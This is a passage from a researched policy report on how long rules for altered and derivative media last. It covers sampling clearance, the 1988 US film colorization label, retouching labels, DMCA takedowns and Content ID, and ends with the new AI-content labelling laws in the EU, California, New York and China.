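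Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *All you need is dialogue* is more cautious, noting that the CJEU did not make sampling presumptively lawful and that nobody yet knows what counts as dialogue. Distributors usually require musicians to promise that they have cleared the rights in a track, whatever defence they might have in court. The ruling's likely effect is that a producer with a plausible claim to pastiche can ask for a better price when negotiating a licence. The post adds that the uncertainty may suit little-known musicians, who can still expect payment when a successful record samples them. IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), advice from an EU service for small businesses, likewise tells producers to get a licence wherever no dialogue is identifiable. Fiedler (2026), in *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit*, adds that an exception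 may not interfere with the normal sale of the original or unreasonably harm its owner.

Germany's record industry fears that the test will be very easy to meet. Its association, the BVMI, told Schwarzkopp that if moving a recognizable sample into another genre and changing its musical setting is enough, it is unclear which commercial samples still need a licence. The association's chairman, Florian Drücke, called the test a potential free pass and believes generative AI developers could use the same reasoning to avoid paying.

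The facts of "Nur mir" give the association reason to worry. The Hamburg judges found a dialogue because the song took a rhythm from a different genre, slowed it and shifted its metre, and a listener who knew Kraftwerk could still recognize it. Much of hip-hop does the same. If other courts find dialogue as readily, a large share of ordinary sampling in Europe will be lawful without a licence. However, the BGH reviews points of law and relied on the Hamburg court's findings. Its ruling allows courts to treat such a track as pastiche, but another court could still decide differently about a less altered loop. Walter, Pelham's own lawyer, accepts that secret borrowing remains illegal.

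### Clearance after 35 years

The clearance system counts as in force. It is a business practice that rests on copyright law, and it has lasted 35 years counting from *Grand Upright*, or a little longer counting from the Beastie Boys' payments in 1989. The law behind it has loosened slowly and in pieces. American parodists gained some protection in 1994. In the western states only, very short borrowings from a composition became safer in 2003, and very short samples of a recording in 2016. Europe's change came in 2026 and relied on a German exception from 2021. In the United States, none of these changes removes the need to clear the most common and valuable kind of sample, a recognizable hook that a producer uses because people already love it.

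The clearance system has probably lasted because so many companies have a reason to keep it. The largest music companies own both old and new recordings, so they receive sample fees as well as pay them. Distributors want to avoid lawsuits and leave it to artists to prove that their samples are cleared. Comics wholesalers had similar power over publishers after 1954, and the Comics Code weakened once specialist shops gave publishers another way to reach readers. Musicians have had other ways to reach listeners since the 1990s, through mixtapes and later online, and many uncleared samples circulate there. But a track that starts to earn money usually has to go through the companies that ask for clearance.

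The individual rulings are harder to assess. *Bridgeport* is still in force after 21 years, but only in four states. Germany's strict treatment of recognizable samples applied to sales of "Nur mir" from December 2002 until June 2021, about eighteen and a half years, and then ended for tracks that qualify as pastiche. The end date is clear in law, but a producer in 2022 would have had to wait four more years to learn whether the restriction had ended.

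## Labels on altered films and photographs

Unlike in the sampling cases, the owners made the alterations in Hollywood in the 1980s, and the people who had made the films objected. Copyright gave directors little help because American law treats a film as work made for hire, so the production company counts as its author (Morse 1992, *Rewards Without Rights*). The directors asked Congress for a right to refuse changes, but Congress instead passed a labeling requirement that lasted three years.

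### Colorization

Colorization meant adding colour to a black-and-white film by computer. According to McNally's *Congressional Limits on Technological Alterations to Film*, a technician copied the film to videotape and fed the signal into a computer, which divided each frame into a grid and recorded the brightness of each segment. An art director picked one key frame in each scene and chose colours for everything in it. The computer applied those colours to the rest of the scene, and the art director corrected any frames where the colours had drifted.

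The broadcaster Ted Turner became the best-known colorizer after he bought MGM's library of more than 3,500 films for $1.25 billion, according to Salon (2026). By November 1986 he was having about 100 of them coloured. Owners expected colour to attract younger viewers and could also claim new copyrights on old films (Museum.tv). In June 1987 the Copyright Office agreed to register colorized films as new works, but not if the owner had added only "relatively few" colours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling on Colorizing a Blow to Directors*.

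John Huston watched a few minutes of the coloured version of *The Maltese Falcon*, the first film he directed, and turned away in disgust. Woody Allen told a Senate subcommittee in May 1987 that "one cannot have a society where artists' work can be changed at will", though he had no objection if a director wanted colour (Los Angeles Times, *Colorization Gets a Senate Hearing*). When colorizers offered to consult the film-makers, Elliot Silverstein of the Directors Guild asked, "Consult with whom?", since most of the film-makers were dead. The colorizers argued that directors did not own their films and that the public preferred colour (Mathews, *Film Directors See Red Over Ted Turner's Movie Tinting*).

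Turner cited his profits as proof of that preference. McNally reports that television programmers were less sure, because a film's ratings rose when it first appeared in colour but often fell back later. The directors said that colorization insulted the artists and misled the audience. Unlike the campaigners against comics, they did not claim that watching would harm anyone.

The directors' argument won outright in France. Huston's heirs sued to stop a French channel from showing a colorized version of his 1950 film *The Asphalt Jungle*, and in November 1988 a court blocked the broadcast. According to Mental Floss' *How (and Why) Are Black and White Films Colorized?*, France's highest court ruled for the family in 1991 based on moral rights. These rights let an author take credit for a work and object to damaging changes, even after selling it.

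### The National Film Preservation Act of 1988

Schwartz's *The National Film Preservation Act of 1988* traces the American label to a draft by Robert Mrazek, a New York congressman. The draft would have let a film's director or screenwriter block altered versions and required owners to retitle colorized films. The Directors Guild expected to lose in the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright, so its allies in the Appropriations Committee added the proposal to a $9.9 billion bill that funded the national parks. James Stewart came to the committee room to support the proposal, and a motion to remove it failed 25 to 20. Stewart had told reporters that President Reagan was "very positive" about stopping colorization, although three years earlier Nancy Reagan had written to a colorizing company to say how much she and the president had enjoyed its version of *Topper*.

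Film studios, broadcasters and members of the Judiciary Committee fought the proposal, and each draft was weaker than the last. The final text let owners alter any film, as long as they labelled certain ones. House negotiators also accepted that the whole Act would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Reagan signed it on 27 September 1988.

The Act required the Librarian of Congress, advised by a board from the film industry and universities, to choose up to 25 important films a year for a National Film Registry. Films had to be at least ten years old. The Registry reached 75 films, including *Casablanca*, *Citizen Kane* and *The Godfather*, and the label rule applied only to films in the Registry. Labels on colorized copies had to read "This is a colorized version of the film originally distributed in black and white", and add that it had been altered "without the participation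 of" the principal director, the screenwriter and the other creators. Copies with other major changes needed a similar label with the words "materially altered".

Enforcement was mild. The Librarian could ask the Attorney General to go to court, and the usual remedy was to make the distributor add the label. A fine of up to $10,000 was possible only for a pattern of wilful violations. Morse writes that film-makers could also sue, but McNally says that only the government could. Morse knew of no film-maker who had tried.

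The Act's term "materially altered" was hard to define. It covered colorization and "other fundamental post-production changes" made for marketing, but exempted the customary work of preparing a film for broadcast, such as inserting commercials. Television stations cut films to fit a time slot, sped them up slightly, and cropped wide pictures to fit a squarer screen, a technique called panning and scanning. Mrazek and his co-sponsor, Sidney Yates, told the House that cutting and speeding up counted as material alterations but cropping did not. In the Senate, Dennis DeConcini said that none of the three counted if it followed industry custom. Both chambers passed the same wording, with both explanations on the record.

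The Librarian, James Billington, did not publish a final definition until August 1990. The House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Amendments Act of 1991* (1991) summarizes it. A distributor needed a label if it cut more than 5 per cent of the running time, with some exceptions, or changed the running time by 5 per cent by speeding up or slowing down the film. A station could therefore usually cut four minutes from a 100-minute classic without a label, but not six.

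McNally noticed that the label could also be false, because it said the creators had taken no part even if the director had approved the changes. The Act compared every copy with the version first shown in cinemas. She therefore thought the restored *Lawrence of Arabia*, which brought back its director's own edit, would need a label saying he had taken no part if the Librarian chose the film. The Librarian later chose it.

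### Why the label ended

On 20 June 1991, three months before the Act was due to expire, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to continue the Registry without the label. DeConcini was a co-sponsor, and the two men had negotiated the 1988 text for the Senate. The Congressional Record's *National Film Preservation Act* (1991) gives their reasons:

- Deciding what counted as a material alteration was not a job the Librarian was qualified to do, and Billington agreed.
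- The label raised the question of whether directors and writers should keep rights in films they did not own. Leahy said that the Judiciary Committees should have considered this fully before Congress passed the rule as part of a spending bill.
- The quarrel endangered preservation work that almost everyone in the industry supported. More than half of the feature films made in the United States before 1951 no longer existed, including 80 per cent of silent films.
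- DeConcini added that a compulsory label made the government interfere with speech that the First Amendment protects.

The first reason explains only part of the decision. Billington told the House committee that labelling had worked well for colorized films and that the disagreements were about other changes. Anybody can recognize colorization, so Congress could have kept a label for that alone. It dropped that label too, probably because the sponsors wanted the preservation money and did not want another fight over moral rights.

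The Act expired on 27 September 1991, according to the House committee, and Congress repealed it on 26 June 1992, according to the U.S. Code's *Secs. 178 to 178l* (1996). The label rule is best dated as ending in 1991, because the Act had already expired when Congress repealed it. Counting to the repeal would give the rule 3.75 years instead of three, and would raise the estimated chance that a similar rule will last five years from 19 to 26 per cent. Distributors had a final definition for less than fourteen months, so in practice the rule lasted an even shorter time.

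The 1992 law kept the Registry and offered owners a seal for approved copies of a film's original version. The seal is voluntary and marks unaltered films, so the label for altered films counts as ended rather than replaced.

The directors had not given up, and in February 1992 Senators Alan Simpson and Howard Metzenbaum introduced the Film Disclosure Act. Mrazek introduced the same text in the House that August. According to Morse, the bill would have covered every film instead of 75 and counted panning and scanning as an alteration. The owner would have had to notify the film's makers, give them 30 days to object, and then describe the changes and any objections on a label. Film-makers could have sued under trademark law if the owner made no honest effort to do this.

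Martin Scorsese testified for the bill. The studios, the video shops, the American Civil Liberties Union and the first Bush administration opposed it. The studios feared that customers would take the label to mean that a film was not worth renting. Morse doubted this, because most viewers could not see any of the changes except colorization and seemed not to mind them. That is a fair reply to the studios, but it also weakens the case for labels. Neither bill passed before Congress adjourned.

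Colorization declined anyway. It was expensive, its novelty had worn off, and in 1994 Turner launched Turner Classic Movies, a cable channel that showed old films in black and white. The film label ended while its supporters were still asking Congress for a stronger one, whereas the comics laws remained law long after most people had stopped worrying about comics.

### Retouched photographs in advertising

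Two decades later, other legislatures tried labels on altered advertisements, because doctors and campaigners worried that artificially slim models encouraged eating disorders.

Israel's law, passed in March 2012, took effect at the start of 2013. Models must show a medical certificate that they are not underweight, and an advertisement must carry a notice if someone has edited the picture to make a model look thinner. The notice must fill at least 7 per cent of the advertisement. The law sets no criminal penalty, so enforcement depends on somebody suing.

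Since 1 October 2017, France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs edited to make a model's figure thinner or fuller. The fine is €37,500, or up to 30 per cent of the cost of the advertising. In June 2023 France adopted a similar rule for influencers' paid posts, which also covers changes to the face. Norway's labelling rule took effect on 1 July 2022. It covers changes to body shape, size and skin, and applies to both influencers and companies. The country's consumer regulator enforces it.

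Reliable figures on compliance are scarce, partly because an inspector needs the original file to tell whether an unlabelled advertisement breaks the law or shows an unedited photograph. On the day the French rule began, the picture agency Getty Images responded by no longer accepting stock photographs retouched to change a model's body shape.

Experiments give little reason to think the labels help viewers. In 2012 Amy Slater, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues reported that women who saw fashion pictures with a warning about digital alteration felt less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw the same pictures without one. The next year members of the same group found no overall benefit, and women who often compared their looks with other people's felt worse when the label named the altered body parts. In a later eye-tracking study, such labels drew viewers' eyes to those parts,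 which may explain why. In 2020 Emilie Danthinne, Francesca Giorgianni and Rachel Rodgers reviewed the experiments and concluded that they did not support using labels to protect body image.

These studies measured how people felt shortly after seeing a few pictures, so they could miss a slow effect. They also could not test whether a label discourages retouching, as Getty's decision suggests it might. None of the three laws appears to have been repealed. Their sponsors can point to a visible response to eating disorders, and nobody gains much by campaigning for the right to retouch photographs without saying so.

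### Ratings and advisory marks

Some labels have lasted for decades. The American film industry replaced its Production Code with ratings on 1 November 1968. The Parental Advisory mark on records came from a 1985 agreement between the record industry and a group of politically connected parents in Washington, and took its standard form in 1990. The Entertainment Software Rating Board began rating video games in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to legislate. Like the Comics Code seal, all three are private rules that an industry adopted partly to avoid government ones.

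| Label | Began | Who decides | Do sellers use it? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film ratings | 1968 | Industry board | Yes, cinemas | In force |
| Parental Advisory | 1985 | Record company | Some shops | In force |
| US altered-film label | 1988 | Distributor, under the Librarian's definition | No | Ended 1991 |
| US game ratings | 1994 | Industry board | Yes, shops and console makers | In force |
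| Israeli retouching label | 2013 | Advertiser | No | On the books, enforcement unclear |
| French retouching label | 2017 | Advertiser | No | On the books, enforcement unclear |
| Norwegian retouching label | 2022 | Advertiser or influencer | No | In force |

Labels seem to last longer when sellers act on them, though strict enforcement is not essential. A cinema can turn a 12-year-old away from an R-rated film, and console makers will not license a game without a rating. A video shop in 1990 had no reason to treat a customer differently because *Casablanca* had been colourised. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers shopping in 2012, 13 per cent managed to buy a game rated for adults, 24 per cent a ticket to an R-rated film, and 47 per cent a CD with the Parental Advisory mark. The music label was the least strictly enforced of the three, yet it has lasted 41 years.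 It costs record companies little, and streaming services have their own version, a small "E" beside the song.

Labels don't depend on an easily judged category as much as the trouble over "materially altered" suggests. It is harder to say whether a film is too violent for a 13-year-old than whether somebody has cut 5 per cent of it, yet film ratings survive because one board decides each case and the industry accepts its answer. Billington had to write a definition that both studios and directors would accept, when one side wanted it broad and the other narrow. The film industry learned from its X rating why it needed to control who awarded the ratings. It had not registered X as a trademark, so pornographers put it on their own films, and in 1990 the industry replaced it with NC-17, which only the board could award.

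The three long-lived labels are all American, private and meant to protect children, while the other four are public rules about altered images, so it is hard to say which feature matters most to how long a label lasts. Private labels also have a legal advantage in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but the ruling did not affect the industry's own ratings.

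A parent who doubts a film's rating can check it by watching the film. A retouching label is harder to check because, like a label on an AI image, it describes how someone made the picture, and often only the maker knows that.

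## Video and music mashups

A mashup combines recognizable parts of two or more existing works, such as the vocals of one song and the music of another, or scenes from a film and a pop song. Unlike photo retouching in advertising, which is meant to go unnoticed, a mashup only works if people recognize its sources. This also makes mashups easy for copyright owners to find.

### The Grey Album

In early 2004 the Los Angeles DJ Brian Burton, who records as Danger Mouse, laid Jay-Z's raps from *The Black Album* over music he had cut together from the Beatles' 1968 "White Album". He pressed about 3,000 copies of *The Grey Album* and gave most of them away. EMI, which owned the Beatles' recordings, told him to stop distributing it, and he did.

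Jay-Z's label was more relaxed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Suppressed album finds voice on Web* reported that the label had released his raps without music to encourage remixes. Its head, Damon Dash, said of Burton's album, "I think it's hot", though he thought Burton should have asked permission. EMI's spokeswoman also complained that Burton had never asked, and said that EMI licensed samples all the time. But Werde's (2004) *Defiant Downloads Rise From Underground* reported that the Beatles did not allow sampling, so asking would probably have been pointless.

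The music activist group Downhill Battle invited websites to offer the album on 24 February, which it named Grey Tuesday. EMI's lawyers sent warning letters the night before. Werde counted more than 150 sites that offered the album anyway. Carioli, in *Black + white = The Grey Album*, put the number at about 170, with at least 400 more turning their pages grey in support. People downloaded more than a million songs that day, equal to about 83,000 complete copies of the twelve-track album, almost 28 times as many as Burton had pressed.

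No court decided whether the protest was legal. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School told Werde that it broke the law, "end of story". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, disagreed. EFF's *Grey Tuesday* (2004) pointed out that federal copyright did not then cover recordings made before 1972, so EMI could rely only on state law. Sony/ATV, which controlled the Lennon and McCartney songs, had a better claim, but EFF thought the protesters had a credible fair use defence.

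EMI backed down. On 1 March Sony/ATV sent a legal notice to the internet provider of Illegal Art, an exhibition site that was hosting the album. According to Illegal Art's *The Grey Album Legal Battle Summarized*, the site got a lawyer from EFF and moved to another provider, and Sony/ATV dropped the matter too. EMI's ban is best scored as dormant, because nobody licensed the album but copies have been easy to find ever since. In 2005 an EMI label released the Gorillaz album *Demon Days*, which Burton had produced.

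### Notice and takedown

Sony/ATV wrote to the provider because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects companies that host files only if they act on valid notices. A notice must identify the work and the file, and state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorized the use.

An uploader can contest a removal by sending a counter-notice that states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The platform then restores the file unless the copyright owner sues.

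No judge reviews the video unless somebody sues, and the takedown process demands more of uploaders than of copyright holders. An uploader who files a counter-notice must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Whoever requests the removal swears under penalty of perjury only that they have authority to act for the copyright holder. Sites also have a reason to comply, since they risk damages if they ignore a valid takedown notice but mostly risk annoying a user if they remove a lawful video.

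Stephanie Lenz's dispute with Universal tested copyright owners' obligations under the takedown system. In February 2007 she posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered Prince's songs, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube for them every day. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2015), he listed videos in which the song was recognizable and "the focus", and skipped those that had only a second of a Prince song or were shot in a noisy bar. His guidelines did not mention fair use. He put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200, and YouTube removed it in June. Her first counter-notice failed because it lacked the required statement under penalty of perjury. She sent another with help from a volunteer lawyer, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July.

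Lenz sued under a clause that allows damages against anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes. Universal argued that fair use merely excuses an infringement, so it did not have to consider fair use before sending a notice. The judges held instead that fair use is "authorized by the law", and that owners must therefore consider it first.

The Ninth Circuit judges also held that an owner needs only a sincere belief that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. In March 2016 they deleted nearly two pages of the opinion, according to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown*. The deleted passages said that the owner's consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive" and approved of leaving some of it to computer algorithms. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, and the two sides settled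 in 2018, before any court had decided whether the video was fair use. Lenz said in EFF's announcement that Universal's review process was now much better.

*Lenz* is still in force after 11 years, but other uploaders have gained little from it because a copyright owner can satisfy it after brief research. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts applied the ruling to Channel 781, a local news outlet that had posted clips of city meetings. The contractor that filmed the meetings had YouTube remove fifteen of the clips, after its employee read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. The judge acknowledged that the employee's analysis "may have been deficient" but ruled against the outlet because he had considered the question. In his blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls predicting this kind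 of defence when the Ninth Circuit decided *Lenz*.

### How Content ID works

Universal's assistant could search by hand for one musician's songs, but not for a whole catalogue on a site growing as fast as YouTube. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for a billion dollars, and YouTube launched Content ID, an automated matching system.

A copyright owner with access to Content ID sends YouTube a reference file, such as a song or a film, and names the countries in which it holds the rights. The software reduces the file to a fingerprint, a compact record of its sounds or images, and compares every upload with the stored fingerprints. If part of an upload matches, YouTube applies the policy the owner chose in advance. The owner can block the video, track it by leaving it up and collecting viewing figures, or monetize it by taking the advertising revenue. YouTube says that more than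 99 per cent of claims come from automatic detection. It now uses a similar system to look for people's faces in deepfakes.

A Content ID claim is not a DMCA notice, so the duty in *Lenz* to consider fair use does not clearly apply to it. When an uploader disputes a claim, a private procedure begins in which the owner has 30 days to release or uphold the claim before it lapses. If the owner upholds it, the uploader can appeal. To reject the appeal, the owner must send a formal takedown request, which removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, and the owner then has to sue or let the video return.

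The latest figures cover 2025 and come from YouTube's own transparency report, as summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*:

| Stage | Number in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 | 100% |
| Disputes by uploaders | 12,840,608 | 0.51% |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| Claims where the owner had to sue or give up | 10,698 | 0.0004% |
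| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 | fewer than 1 in 23 million |

Content ID claims rose 14 per cent from 2024 to 2025. There were 722 million in the first half of 2021, the earliest period YouTube reported, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Only 4,454 owners used Content ID in 2025, but they accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site.

The low dispute rate does not show that nearly all the claims are correct, because some uploaders don't know that they can object and others fear a strike. The high success rate of disputes is not a good measure of error either, because people tend to dispute the claims they expect to beat, and an uploader also wins when the owner never answers. Uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of takedown requests sent through YouTube's public web form, about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims. The most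 likely reason is that a takedown removes the video, while most Content ID claims only take its income.

### The Downfall parodies

In a scene from the 2004 German film *Downfall*, Hitler rages at his generals in the bunker. People made parodies by adding English subtitles in which he raged about video games, Kanye West, the iPad or the New York Mets. Many of these parodies disappeared from YouTube on 20 April 2010 because Constantin Film, which owned the rights, had blocked them through Content ID. The film's director, Oliver Hirschbiegel, did not seem to mind the parodies, according to TheWrap's *Hitler Parody Disappearing From YouTube*.

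EFF objected that the system let an owner disable a remix without anyone considering whether it was fair use. Brad Templeton, a member of EFF's board, had made a version in which Hitler complained about takedowns, and Constantin's claim blocked that too. But a block could be easy to lift. A reader of Templeton's blog commented that YouTube had blocked his own parody immediately after he uploaded it and unblocked it as soon as he disputed the claim (Brad Ideas' *Studio does content-ID takedown of my Hitler video about takedowns* (2010)).

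The blocking had stopped by October 2010, after about six months, and advertisements ran on some of the parodies instead. No court was involved. The blocking therefore counts as replaced by a claim on the advertising revenue.

### Permission to break encryption

People who make videos from film clips can violate the DMCA before they upload anything, because it also bans breaking the encryption on a DVD, even to make a copy that would be fair use. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office, but each exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it.

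EFF asked for an exemption for remix videos, with support from the Organization for Transformative Works, whose members included makers of fan videos. The film industry opposed exemptions of this sort. At the hearings in 2009 it demonstrated that a teacher who wanted a clip could point a camcorder at a television screen. In July 2010 the Librarian allowed makers of non-commercial videos to break the encryption on DVDs in order to copy short portions for criticism or comment. The exemption has survived every review since:

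| Year | Sources that makers of non-commercial videos may copy from |
|---|---|
| 2010 | DVDs |
| 2012 | DVDs and online services. Paid commissions also qualify if the client's use is non-commercial |
| 2015 | DVDs, online services and Blu-ray discs |
| 2018 | The same, in one simplified rule shared with other users |
| 2021 | The same |
| 2024 | The same, until October 2027 |

The encryption exemption has a three-year term, as the label on altered films did. Unlike the label, it has lasted 16 years, mostly because an organization with volunteer lawyers has applied for it every time. Renewal has also been easier since 2018, because supporters can file a short petition if the facts have not changed.

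The ban on breaking the encryption is still in force. The exemption covers only the person who makes the video. Nobody may sell or share software designed to break the encryption, even though a fan may lawfully use it. An affectionate video that doesn't comment on anything may not qualify for the exemption.

### The Oslo study

In 2019, researchers at the University of Oslo interviewed 30 producers of music mashups from 14 EU countries and the United States, and surveyed 92. *Mashup music as expression displaced and expression foregone* (Hui 2021) reports the results, which are the best evidence on how the platforms' rules affected mashup makers.

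In the survey, 98 per cent of producers had received a notice or takedown. Fifty-seven per cent had had an account blocked or deleted, which can mean losing years of work and every follower at once. Sixty-six per cent had stopped using a platform because of its takedown system, and 56 per cent felt less motivated to make mashups. Among those whose work a platform had blocked or removed, 59 per cent had not disputed it, and most of those who did lost. YouTube's uploaders, by comparison, win two in three disputes. Mashup producers presumably lose more often because their work does contain the songs that the software finds in it.

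Twenty-seven per cent said that takedowns had greatly affected the content and sound of mashups, and another 39 per cent said somewhat. Some producers shifted the pitch of a sample or chose a less famous song to get past the software. Thirty-five per cent said that a platform had automatically altered their work, for example by removing the sound from a video. One producer built a separate site as a refuge for mashups, but its British domain registrar took it down after a complaint under American law.

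The researchers recruited survey participants through social media (mainly Twitter), personal messages, online forums and word of mouth. Nobody has a list of all mashup producers, so a random sample was impossible. Producers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the takedown figures, but those who had given up were harder to reach, which would lower them. The researchers picked the interviewees for variety, so the interviews show what can happen to a producer but not how often. The survey counted anyone who had ever had a takedown, so a producer with one blocked track out of two hundred counts the same as one who lost everything. The study is therefore good evidence that takedowns were a normal part of the hobby in 2019, but weak evidence of what share of mashups disappeared.

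Hui argues that platforms treated mashups as infringing although no American or European court had ruled on one. The lack of rulings doesn't show that mashups are lawful. Most use long, recognizable stretches of at least two hit songs, which is harder to defend as fair use than a two-second sample. But Hui is right that matching software cannot determine whether a mashup is lawful. YouTube, Facebook and Audible Magic, which does the matching for SoundCloud, told the European Commission in 2019 that their systems could not judge context.

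### Laws written for users

In November 2012, Canada tried to protect mashups by adding an exception for user-made content to its Copyright Act. An individual may use a published work to make a new one, and let a website distribute it, if the purpose is non-commercial, the maker names the source where reasonable, the maker has grounds to think the copy used was legal, and the new work does no substantial harm to the market for the old one.

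A home video like Lenz's easily qualifies for the Canadian exception, and many mashups probably do too. But the exception is a defence in court, and hardly anybody has needed to use it. It doesn't require YouTube to keep a video up or stop copyright owners from blocking matching videos in Canada. The reform that created it also banned breaking digital locks, with no exception for remixers, so in that respect Canadian video makers are worse off than American ones.

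Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes sites such as YouTube liable for infringing material their users upload. A site avoids liability if it makes its best efforts to get licences and to block works that owners have identified, removes infringing files quickly, and tries to stop them from being uploaded again. In practice, a large site can do this only with software that checks uploads against those works.

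This time the restriction itself alarmed the public. Opponents called the draft a "meme ban" because they expected filtering software to block jokes it could not recognize. More than five million people signed a petition against it, YouTube urged its creators to protest, and tens of thousands of people marched in German cities in March 2019. Days later the European Parliament passed the directive by 348 votes to 274, after a motion to allow separate votes on its articles had failed by five votes.

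The final text required member states to let users rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. It also required platforms to offer a complaints procedure with human review. Poland asked the EU's top court to strike out the duty to filter. In April 2022 the court upheld the duty, provided that platforms do not use filters that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. YouTube and other platforms had told the Commission that their software could not make that distinction.

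Germany's law, in force since August 2021, presumes that certain uploads are lawful. The upload must combine the borrowed material with something else and use less than half of the original work. It must also either stay within a small limit, such as 15 seconds of music or film, or carry a flag from the uploader claiming an exception. The platform then normally leaves it up until the owner's complaint is decided. The platform must also pay authors for parodies and pastiches. A three-minute mashup is far over the 15-second limit, so its maker needs the flag. The EU court's 2026 ruling on pastiche gives the maker a better argument for using it.

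Other countries were slow to write the directive into their own laws, and Poland, the last, did so only in 2024. The protesters were wrong that memes would disappear, but they were right that the law would make filters harder to remove. YouTube had chosen to use matching software, and European law now more or less requires it.

### Payment and prohibition

Content ID has been in force for 19 years, longer than any of the rulings meant to protect remixers from wrongful removal. *Lenz* and the European court's decision on filters both still stand, but far more cases have been settled through Content ID, before reaching a court. Hardly any mashup gets as far as a judge, because the maker would have to dispute the claim, appeal, risk a strike and then be sued.

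The private rule has also survived because it is no longer mainly a ban. Copyright owners chose to monetize more than 90 per cent of the claims they made in 2025, and by December 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion through Content ID. YouTube avoids lawsuits, and most uploaders keep their videos online. If Lenz posted her video today, Universal would probably just take any advertising revenue, since monetizing is the most common policy for music, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

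This resembles the 1909 licence for piano rolls, but there a composer cannot refuse a cover version, and the performer keeps whatever is left after paying the fee. A copyright owner using Content ID can switch from monetizing a video to blocking it at any time, and usually takes all the revenue from it. Owners have come to prefer payment, but uploaders have not gained a right to keep a video up by paying.

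The 90 per cent figure overstates the change for mashups because it covers every kind of video, including holiday films with a song in the background. A mashup of two songs involves at least four sets of rights, two in the recordings and two in the compositions. If the owners disagree, YouTube applies the strictest policy. If each owner blocked 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a two-song mashup would stay up 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), and a ten-song mashup, with twenty sets of rights, only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). The true odds are probably better, because three companies hold much of the repertoire and owners' decisions are therefore not independent, but the chance of a block still rises with every song.

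Licences between platforms and record companies have not solved the problem either. SoundCloud signed deals with all three major companies between 2014 and 2016, partly so that unauthorized remixes and mashups could stay up. In the Oslo survey three years later, 69 per cent of producers said SoundCloud made sharing mashups particularly difficult, compared with 51 per cent for YouTube.

YouTube's newest remedy for music copyright claims doesn't help mashup creators. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that since 3 November, creators in most countries outside the European Economic Area have been able to replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental, an option American creators already had. YouTube then removes the claim. This is a good solution for a cooking video, but it would remove the songs that make a video a mashup.

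## AI-generated content: labelling and deepfake laws

The American film label of 1988 covered 75 films. Since September 2025, laws have required labels or hidden marks on the output of most large AI generators. Other laws ban certain deepfakes, mainly sexual images of real people and false depictions of candidates before an election. Legislators have already postponed or amended some of these rules, and judges have struck down others.

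### Who must label what

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a way to detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on sale | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users | Label deepfakes and some unreviewed text | 2 August 2026 | The same |
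| California AI Transparency Act | Generators with over a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark, offer a visible label and a free detector | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York synthetic performer law | Makers of advertisements | Disclose computer-generated performers | 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| China's labelling measures | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | Add, check and preserve visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |

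Under Article 50, a provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, must build in a mark that software can read. A deployer, who uses the system professionally, must add a notice that people can see or hear. Someone who makes a deepfake purely for private purposes has no duty to label it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a deepfake. The content must closely resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and it must be able to pass as real. A synthetic politician giving a speech qualifies, but mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement do not. Obvious satire, art and fiction still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. Text about matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial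 responsibility. This exception probably covers most newspapers.

The guidelines are also relevant to two older disputes. They count colourising a black-and-white film as minor editing, so Ted Turner would not need a machine-readable mark for a version of *Casablanca* coloured by AI. They do require a mark for changes to the shape of somebody's body.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking. The fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company but the lower for a small one (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before 2 August.

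Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list does not include xAI or Midjourney. A company that does not sign must prove its compliance another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

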